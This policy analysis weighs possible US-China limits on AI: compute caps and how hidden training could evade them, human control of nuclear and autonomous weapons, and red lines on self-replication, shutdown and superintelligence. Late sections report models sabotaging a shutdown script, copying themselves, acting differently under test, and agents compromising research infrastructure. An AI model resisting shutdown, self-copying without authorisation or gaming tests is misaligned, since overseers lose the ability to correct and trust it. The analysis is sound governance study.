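| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
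| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² | Free |
| Keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only at a declared site that inspectors can visit |

The draft's basic promise is not to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability. The draft therefore treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to judge a developer's purpose, a task that makes the Biological Weapons Convention so hard to verify.

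For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and an estimate of the compute, and give officials access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so each country could veto the other's medium-sized projects. Only training methods on an approved list would be legal. Officials could exempt larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, but either country could block an exemption.

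The ban would start below the amount of compute used to train models already in use. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train another with as much compute without an exemption.

The limit on clusters is there to support the cap. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, they would reach 10²² in about 18 days, but to reach 10²⁴ they would need

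10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic, which the chips perform faster, and get 7.3 days for a run that needs approval and two years for a banned one. On either assumption, an undeclared cluster of the permitted size could easily do the first kind of run without approval, but would take years to do the second.

### Finding a hidden run

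Declared sites would be the easiest to inspect. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared computation to see whether the results matched. If doubts remained, they could have the power cut. New chips would also be fairly easy to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

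Chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the sites it has located hold only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and none of those below. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of cooling equipment found on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10,000-chip threshold for detection comes from a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller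 sites, but a government trying to hide a site might manage to hide a larger one.

The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each proposed cap, and the 10²⁶-operation threshold used in law, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| Chips at the site | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
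| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

A low cap leaves more room for error about where the danger starts but is much harder to verify. A thousand hidden chips could exceed the institute's cap in a month but would need eight years to exceed a cap of 10²⁶.

### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and co-authors (2024) that the amount needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ two years after signing would match a run of 10²⁵ × 3² = 9 × 10²⁵ at signing. Both countries could respect the cap and still build much stronger models.

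Ho and co-authors estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over two years, that interval allows for anything from a 3-fold to a 28-fold reduction in the compute needed. Their estimate also predates the first reasoning models, so the current rate may be different.

If the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of three a year, then a little over four years after the institute's draft was signed, an unmonitored run of 10²² operations could match a run of 10²⁴ at signing. Sixteen undeclared chips could complete the smaller run in 18 days. To prevent this, the draft also bans research that would make frontier training more efficient. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because progress can also come in jumps. The transformer,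 the design behind most language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress.

They think a research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But a few people with a new idea don't need a large building, and the Soviet Union kept a far bigger biological weapons programme secret for about 15 years. The compute cap would therefore depend on a ban that is much harder to check than the cap.

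### Compute outside the training run

A training cap also leaves out the compute that a model uses when it runs. The institute's draft counts only computation that changes a model's parameters, but reasoning models give better answers when they run for longer. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so 10²⁴ operations would let DeepSeek-V3 produce about 14 trillion tokens, nearly as much text as it was trained on. A developer could train another model on the best of that text, and only that training would count towards the cap. Scher and colleagues accept that controlling how people run models would require more intrusive inspections, which is one reason they want countries to stop before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run.

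Developers could also split a model's training into smaller runs. The draft's definition of a training run does not explain how to add up successive runs on the same model, so a developer might try 100 runs of just under 10²², each too small to need approval. Drafters could close this gap by counting all the compute that has gone into a model.

Scattered training is harder to prevent. Ten groups of 16 chips in different buildings could together reach 10²⁴ in about six months if poor connections did not slow the training. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so this would clearly be a breach. But an inspector who visited one building would see only a cluster of legal size. Koopmanschap and Barten expect training methods that need less communication between chips to make such arrangements easier.

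### Changing the number

Governments would have to keep lowering the cap as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly and that it could lower the cap when a model matched earlier performance with less compute. They point out that the European Commission can already update the EU's threshold without the full approval of Parliament. Under the institute's draft, the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China accepted it.

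Each revision would reopen the question of where to stop. The need for revisions would also favour whichever country wanted a looser cap. Better algorithms loosen a fixed cap in practice, so a country that benefited from them would only have to refuse to lower it.

Governments could avoid annual bargaining by agreeing at the start to divide the cap by three every year. They would then have one rule to defend instead of a series of numbers. But if the compute needed were halving every five months, the fastest rate in the interval above, the cap would be more than five times too high within three years.

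Companies would press for a higher cap. Finke expects businesses with money at stake to try to meet the formal conditions for relaxing an agreement, whether or not AI had become safer. Finke proposes a fixed period without changes, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. Any country could still withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so the other members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

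### Less time to respond

Even a complete halt to frontier training would become harder to enforce if countries kept adding chips. Gan models a pause in which one country starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work, it would advance through its own research and by copying the leader, which would close about 11 per cent of the gap each month. Copying slows as the gap narrows, so catching up would take 12 months instead of six. But total compute doubles every six months in the model, which speeds up the follower's own research, so a country that cheated later in the pause could catch up faster.

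Inspections would then have to find violations faster. As the first section explained, Gan's payoffs require a 32 per cent chance of discovery before the cheat catches up. If inspectors make *m* discoveries a month on average and have *t* months to act, their chance of success is 1 − e^(−*mt*), which reaches 32 per cent when *m* = 0.383/*t*. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, in the same units as the payoffs, and mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race. Both will therefore pay for enough monitoring only if

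27 × 0.383 / *t* ≤ 1.5, or *t* ≥ 6.9 months.

| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

In this example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to almost 32 months, while doubling it would prevent an agreement from the start. Closer rivals would have less time. On the first day of the pause, a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months.

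These dates depend on illustrative inputs and on the assumption that overtaking a paused rival is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the 36-month pause while its rival cheated would still be first to build AI that surpassed human experts in every field. The shrinking time to respond matters only if a country could use a temporary lead, for example to attack its rival's data centres. The model still suggests a gap in any agreement that caps training runs but not chips, because the time to respond shrinks only as compute grows.

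### Other lines based on compute

"No larger than today's largest run" sounds simpler than a cap stated as a power of ten, and it would let countries avoid arguing about where danger begins. But developers rarely publish how much compute a run used, so outsiders often don't know. The parties would first have to establish and write down the size of the largest run, which would turn the rule back into a numerical cap. Companies would also have a reason to start an enormous run before the signing, or to exaggerate the size of one they had already finished. The rule also wouldn't limit gains from better algorithms.

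A halt on new frontier training is closer to a ban on a kind of act. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, would have the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. A halt removes the argument over how large a new frontier model may be, but the treaty would still have to define "frontier", probably with a number. Inspectors would also have to tell training from ordinary use, because data centres would still run existing models. They could be much surer about a site that was switched off, but switching off every site would mean losing AI services people already use.

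A limit on processing speed is easier to check than a limit on total training compute, because inspectors could estimate a site's top speed by counting its chips, without reconstructing what those chips had done over the past year. Two of the treaty proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey would cap both. One sets the maximum speed at 10¹⁹ operations a second, roughly the top speed of 10,000 H100s. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would take more than three years at that speed. The other proposal has the same cap on total compute but allows ten times the speed, so the same run would take about four months.

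A rule that no large cluster may exist outside a declared site would come closest to a bright line. An inspector who found 5,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse would not need to know whether they had performed 10²³ operations or 10²⁵. The rule would still need a number to define a large cluster, and 16 chips is no more natural than 8 or 100. But a country with a secret AI programme would probably need far more chips than that, so an honest counting error would rarely affect the result. Countries could set the minimum at a size their inspectors had some chance of finding, then lower it as detection improved. The rule would not limit what happened at declared sites, so countries would also need a cap or a halt.

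### Can governments count AI?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI is a general-purpose capability that does not suit the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control. The same model can draft a legal document and then a fraudulent email, with "no inspectable change in inventory". They expect that China would sign an agreement and cheat, while American law would hold American companies to it. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips and develop its own AI as fast as possible.

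Inspectors cannot sort trained models into weapons and civilian tools. A compute cap avoids that problem because it applies before a model exists, whatever the model's purpose. The drawback is that it therefore restricts useful models along with dangerous ones.

Dodge and Hochberg's claim that AI's inputs cannot be inspected is less convincing, at least for chips. The export controls they recommend also require somebody to track chips. They cite a case in which Singapore charged three men who had allegedly misrepresented where servers were going, which shows that tracking is unreliable today but not that chips cannot be counted. They could reply that export controls do not depend on China's cooperation, but these controls cannot assure China about American training, so they cannot produce reciprocal restraint.

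Those controls may also have made an agreement on compute harder to reach. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the United States turned an idea for making AI safer into a way of holding China back, beginning with broad export controls in October 2022. Chinese negotiators might therefore see a compute cap as another attempt to hold China back. Dodge and Hochberg, however, think any limit would help China catch up.

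Both fears have some basis, depending on what the countries limit. An equal cap on each training run would restrict the United States more, because American companies have more chips and could otherwise do larger runs. A freeze on the number of chips would disadvantage China more, because it would preserve the American lead. Combining the two limits would require each side to concede something.

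## Can human control of weapons serve as the line?

Human control could serve as the line for the decision to use nuclear weapons, but probably not for weapons in general. Neither the United States nor China seems to want a machine to make the nuclear decision, so each has a reason to keep the rule even if it cannot check whether the other does. With drones and missile defences, however, an army can gain a large advantage by letting software choose targets. Governments also disagree about how much a person must do to count as being in control.

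### What the two governments have said

When President Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes this from the White House's account.

Xi's talks with President Trump in 2026 covered more but produced less agreed wording. In September, both governments announced their AI dialogue and incident channel in nearly identical sentences, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. China's account added that "AI must be kept under human control". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (SI), but China's statement still called it AI.

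After the November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", AsiaOne reports. In the same interview, he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. These are three different rules. The first would cover every drone strike, while the last would let a machine run an operation that a person had started.

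Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to China's account they should keep AI "always under human control". The Chinese phrase does not confirm Bessent's version, because the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found it in general AI ethics norms that a Chinese government expert committee issued in 2021. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how an agreement on military decisions would work.

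| Date | What the statement covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | White House's written account |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Both governments' written accounts |
| September 2026 | Human control of AI in general | China's written account |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, or only in major ones | Bessent's interview |
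| November 2026 | Human control of AI in general | China's account |

Of these statements, only the one from 2024 is both in a government's written account and specifically about weapons.

### Why the nuclear version stands out

The rule that humans decide whether to launch nuclear weapons is close to a focal point because no obvious alternative lies near it. A government that wanted a looser rule would have to say which launches a machine could order, and nothing would distinguish those from others it might add later. The rule also builds on the existing nuclear taboo, so governments would not have to persuade anyone that nuclear weapons are a special case.

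Human control of nuclear weapons would also require little change from either side. In 2022, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar promises. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built in the 1980s to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders, reportedly left the final decision to officers in a bunker. Leaders have their own reasons to be cautious, because a machine that could launch missiles by itself would take the most important decision in a war away from them, and a software fault could start a war.

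### A decision nobody outside can see

The 2024 sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the work before it. A government could use AI to interpret radar signals, choose targets and recommend a response, and still leave the final decision to a person. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

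A rule that requires a human to make the decision can be met even though the person's approval may mean little. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he did not trust the new system. Another officer, with a few minutes to decide and a system that had been reliable for years, might accept the warning.

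Outsiders would also struggle to detect an outright breach of the rule. Removing the need for human approval could take only a software update, which would change nothing visible in satellite photographs of missile silos or submarines. The government could reverse the update before inspectors arrived. Neither country is likely to let the other examine its nuclear command network, because the same knowledge would help an attacker disable it. The rule therefore resembles the ban on biological weapons, which is clearly worded but hard to verify.

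A government could show visitors some physical safeguards, such as keys that two officers must turn to launch a missile. But this would prove only that people carry out the launch order, not that a person gave it. A rule that the president or a legally designated successor must give every launch order would be clearer than "human control", though no easier to check.

### In the loop and on the loop

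Writers on autonomous weapons usually distinguish three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that particular attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or can stop it.

These terms describe what the person is able to do, not how carefully they do it. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they spent about 20 seconds on each target an AI system proposed in Gaza, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military disputed the account and said analysts were required to check each target independently.

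An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours. An officer who spends ten minutes on each would need 167 hours, or about a week without sleep. Both officers would be in the loop, but if about 100 of the targets were mistakes, the first would probably miss many of them. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it.

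The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to rule out people merely rubber-stamping attacks. Governments have not agreed on a definition. Most versions require that the person understands the weapon and its surroundings, has enough time and information to judge the attack, and can stop it. All of these are matters of degree, so the word "meaningful" turns a seemingly qualitative limit into a quantitative one without a number. Two governments could disagree about whether 20 seconds is enough time to judge an attack, just as they could about whether a training run exceeded a cap.

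The United States and China also start from different definitions. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not require a person to approve each attack. In 2018, China told the UN talks that a lethal autonomous weapon has at least five features, including no human control at any point in its task and no way to stop it once it has started. A drone with an off switch would fall outside this definition, so China could support a ban on weapons that meet it and still build very autonomous ones.

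### Weapons that already choose

For decades, navies have used weapons that can fire without human approval. The American Phalanx, a ship's gun that entered service in 1980, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile on its own. The missile may be only seconds away, so requiring a human to approve every shot would leave the ship almost defenceless. Any realistic limit on autonomous weapons would need an exception for defences like this, and governments would then argue about what else counts as defensive.

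Keeping a person in the loop does not always prevent mistakes either. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery wrongly classified a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both armies towards more autonomous drones. A small attack drone normally needs a radio link to its pilot, and the enemy can often cut that link in the last few hundred metres. Some drones therefore let the pilot pick a target on the screen, and software steers the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An army that needed five to ten drones for each hit would need only one or two.

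Such a drone still has a human in the loop, since the pilot chose the target. But its makers could extend its role in small steps. The software might find the same vehicle again after losing sight of it, then attack a similar vehicle if the first was gone, and later search a whole area for any vehicle of that type. No single step looks like the point where people gave up control, so salami tactics can easily erode the line. Someone examining the wreckage might also be unable to tell which of these functions the operator had switched on.

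### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN convention that also produced the ban on blinding lasers. In 2023, the convention's members told a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. Many governments favour banning autonomous weapons that people cannot adequately control and regulating the rest. But the group works by consensus, so any member can block a text.

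UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026, but none was in force at the end of that year. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes the existing framework of rules as contested and incomplete. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further talks in New York, where no single country has a veto. Russia voted against, and in 2025 both Russia and the United States opposed a similar resolution. A treaty could go ahead without them, as the mine ban did, but it would not restrain the countries that matter most for an AI arms race.

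The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a sharper line than meaningful human control. Since 2021, it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. A rule about the type of target avoids arguments over how long an officer spent on a decision. It also has a precedent, since most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, which attack whoever steps on them without anyone's approval. But an army could comply formally and lose little, because a drone that attacks vehicles would still kill the people inside.

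### What American and Chinese experts propose

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. AsiaOne reports that neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

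Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. He also wants protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare, and wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Sisson proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. A country under attack might not be able to tell whether the attack was ordered or caused by a malfunction, and could have only minutes to respond.

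Sisson's rule has a weakness for the same reason. A country that found an intruder in its nuclear command network would not know whether a person or a program had started the attack, so it could not tell whether its rival had broken the rule. A ban on all cyberattacks against these systems would avoid this problem, but it would be harder to agree on because both countries' intelligence agencies would probably want to keep the option of using such attacks.

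Jiang also suggests a military hotline, through which one government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that hotlines would be much use. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on the existing hotline after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days.

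Other sceptics doubt that the official talks will lead to limits. Lonergan points out that the new dialogue and incident channel have no means of verification or enforcement and would not slow either country's AI development. She regards them as confidence-building measures, which can make accidental escalation less likely without limiting anyone's weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can follow it up. The delegations have not always been well matched either. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts to talks on military AI in Geneva in May 2024, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

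Both governments are also wary of slowing themselves down. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reports that Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and that Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. Dodge and Hochberg's objection that China would cheat is strong against a limit on useful weapons, but weaker against a rule that neither side gains much by breaking.

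### Keeping the line without inspectors

The nuclear rule could last without inspection if a government prefers to keep humans in charge as long as its rival probably does too. The table gives one state's payoffs, with invented numbers.

| | The rival keeps humans in charge | The rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep humans in charge** | 3 | 0.5 |
| **Automate** | 2.5 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that can cheat unseen always gains by doing so. Here, a state that secretly automates falls from 3 to 2.5, because the risk of an accidental war outweighs the benefit of a faster response. It would automate only if it thought its rival had probably done so. If *r* is the chance that the rival has automated, keeping humans in charge is better when

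3 − 2.5*r* > 2.5 − 1.5*r*, or *r* < 0.5.

A government therefore only needs to think its rival is more likely than not to be complying, and doesn't need proof. Public promises like the one in 2024 can help by making each side's intentions common knowledge, even though they prove nothing about either side's software.

The result depends on how safe each government feels. If one feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could order a reply, automating while its rival kept humans in charge might be worth 3.5 to it instead of 2.5. It would then automate no matter what it thought the rival was doing. China has more reason for this fear than the United States because it has far fewer warheads. Missile submarines that can survive a first strike, and agreements not to attack nuclear command systems, may therefore protect the rule better than inspections. This is a good argument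 for the red lines Sisson and Jiang propose around command systems.

Wider limits on autonomous weapons lack this advantage. If software multiplies a drone's chance of hitting its target by four or more, each army gains by using it whatever the other does, and neither can see what software the other's drones run. The limit would also have to hold during a war, when commanders would lose soldiers by keeping it. The rule that submarines must warn merchant ships lasted only weeks under similar pressure in 1939, although a sinking is much easier to notice than a change in software.

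## Can a limit on AI autonomy serve as the line?

A limit on AI autonomy could serve as the line if it forbade a specific act that inspectors could look for, but most of the limits proposed so far forbid an ability or process that develops gradually. Governments could fairly easily accept a ban on AI systems that copy themselves or that nobody can shut down, but such a ban would barely slow the AI race. A ban on superintelligence or on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same) would slow it more. But AI companies are approaching both gradually, and a rival government cannot see how close they are.

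### Where the proposals came from

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and stated that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help. According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a wider campaign began on 22 September 2025, backed by more than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations. Its *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The call names no particular line, but the campaign's examples include bans on self-replication, self-improvement without human authorisation, and systems that people cannot immediately shut down.

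By December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement. The United States and China had only their AI dialogue, their incident channel and loosely worded statements about human control. In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The missed deadline is weak evidence against the lines themselves, because 15 months is a very short time to negotiate a treaty.

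That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that the bill has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

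Under the bill, the new department would have to seek international agreements, but the American ban would not depend on them. China would therefore have little reason to hold back in return, just as the Soviet Union had little reason to hold back on biological weapons. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent, unilateral ban but thinks a temporary pause may be necessary.

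| Proposed ban | Is it a difference in kind? | Can a rival see a breach? | Has anyone crossed it? | What would each side give up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Yes, if it covers only unauthorised copies | Only if copies spread | In laboratory tests | Little, except some cyberweapons |
| Systems nobody can shut down | Only in extreme cases | Rarely before an emergency | Yes, if it covers models anyone can download | Little, unless it covers those models |
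| Recursive self-improvement | Only once people play no part | Not without company records | Partly | Faster research |
| Superintelligence | No | No | Depends on the definition | Any advantage it expects to gain |

### Self-replication

*AI governance through global red lines* argues that self-replication is easier to define than "power-seeking", because it involves identifiable actions. Power-seeking could include writing persuasively or asking for a faster computer.

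AI systems already copy themselves in ordinary use. When a coding agent hands part of a job to a subagent, it often starts another copy of the same model. A workable ban on self-copying would have to cover only copies on computers whose owners had not authorised them.

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models had copied themselves, one in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent. The researchers had told them to do it, so the experiment showed that the models were able to copy themselves, not that humans had lost control of them. The Beijing scientists' wording might forbid these models because it covers what a system is able to do, while a ban on unauthorised copying would still allow them.

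Outsiders could not see a model copying itself inside a company's data centre. If it spread across the internet, its victims might find it, but they would struggle to tell whether a government had released it or lost control of it. Most governments would give up little by accepting a ban on self-copying models, since their own agencies could not easily recall one that had spread. Some intelligence services might still object, because self-copying software can be useful for sabotage. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010, spread this way.

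### Shutting a system down

Whether people can shut a system down depends on who has to do it, how quickly, and what else would stop working, so it is not a yes-or-no question. A company can cut the power to its own data centre, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A literal ban on systems that people cannot shut down would therefore forbid companies to release models openly. That would be a significant sacrifice for China, where companies such as DeepSeek publish their models this way.

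A narrower ban could cover systems that resist being shut down. In 2025, Palisade Research, an American safety group, told OpenAI's o3 to allow itself to be shut down, and the model still sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. People could have stopped it by other means. Similarly, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering in July 2026 that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026).

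Inspectors could watch a company practise shutting a system down, but a successful drill might not prove much, because some models behave differently when they detect a test. Experts raised this problem at a December 2025 meeting in London, described in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*.

Governments and companies already want to be able to turn their systems off, so a breach would probably be an accident. In that case, a prompt warning to the rival would be more useful than a threat of punishment.

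### Superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can either match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. In an interview excerpt that Grabien published as *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described it as AI too powerful for people to control or turn off. The same model could meet one definition and not the other, since it might outperform people at most tasks and still have a working off switch. Current models already match people at many tasks, so the bill's reach depends heavily on how "broad" is interpreted.

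*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes a 2025 statement by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others. They wanted a prohibition on building superintelligence to last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. Two rival governments using this condition would have to agree on which scientists' views count toward the consensus.

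A rival could not see superintelligence from outside, which is why Scher and colleagues back up their ban with a compute cap.

Governments disagree about what they would lose by giving it up. Trump told the General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A government that shared this view but also feared losing control would have to weigh the two. Suppose that building superintelligence alone is worth 5 and mutual restraint is worth 3, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. If the builder loses control with probability *u* and then suffers a loss of *L*, building it is worth 5(1 − *u*) − *Lu*. Restraint is better when

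*u* > 2 / (5 + *L*).

Any chance above 5 per cent is enough if the loss is 35, but the chance must be above 20 per cent if the loss is 5. Both thresholds apply only if the rival also holds back. A government that expects its rival to build superintelligence anyway cannot remove the danger by stopping alone.

### Has AI already crossed these lines?

Critics of the Global Call object that few of its example limits have a clear trigger, and that AI may already have crossed some of them. For instance, current models may already give some help to people trying to make weapons of mass destruction.

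The American bill has a similar problem. It would ban anyone from developing, owning, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. According to Roll Call, these include the ability to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) also lists hacking into computers and automating AI research, and notes that the sponsors' press release attributed both abilities to existing models. Reason opposes the bill, but this criticism rests on the sponsors' description of those models.

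Rivals would find it hard to enforce a line that both had already crossed. If they exempted existing models, they would need a second line to decide which new ones broke the rule. If they enforced the original line, each would have to withdraw systems its companies used every day. The United States and the Soviet Union did give up existing weapons under the INF Treaty, but inspectors could count the missiles as they were destroyed.

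Campaigners reply that the chemical and biological weapons bans also began as broad statements and that experts can supply the details later. The chemical ban partly supports this, since the Geneva Protocol eventually led to the much more detailed Chemical Weapons Convention. But that took 68 years, and the biological ban still has no inspections after more than 50. The Protocol also didn't have to set an allowed amount, whereas a ban on AI self-improvement would have to specify how much AI could help with AI research, since it already does.

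Some campaigners also argue that a threshold can be arbitrary and still work. They compare it to safety rules for nuclear plants, which might limit the chance of a catastrophe to one in 10,000 a year, even though no natural break separates that figure from slightly higher or lower ones. However, a national regulator can enforce its limit alone, whereas rival governments have to agree that a breach has occurred.

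### AI-run AI research

People are gradually handing over the work of building the next model to AI. Researchers choose what to study, design experiments, write code, run training and analyse the results, and AI can take over part of any of these jobs. The handover is therefore a matter of degree, although recursive self-improvement looks like a difference in kind because people either take part in building the next model or they don't.

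OpenAI estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. The table gives figures from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On the shorter tasks, agents gained a little over three percentage points a month on average, and no single step marked the start of self-improvement. Agents also succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models. Under a 50 per cent limit, OpenAI would have broken the rule in one part of its research and complied in another.

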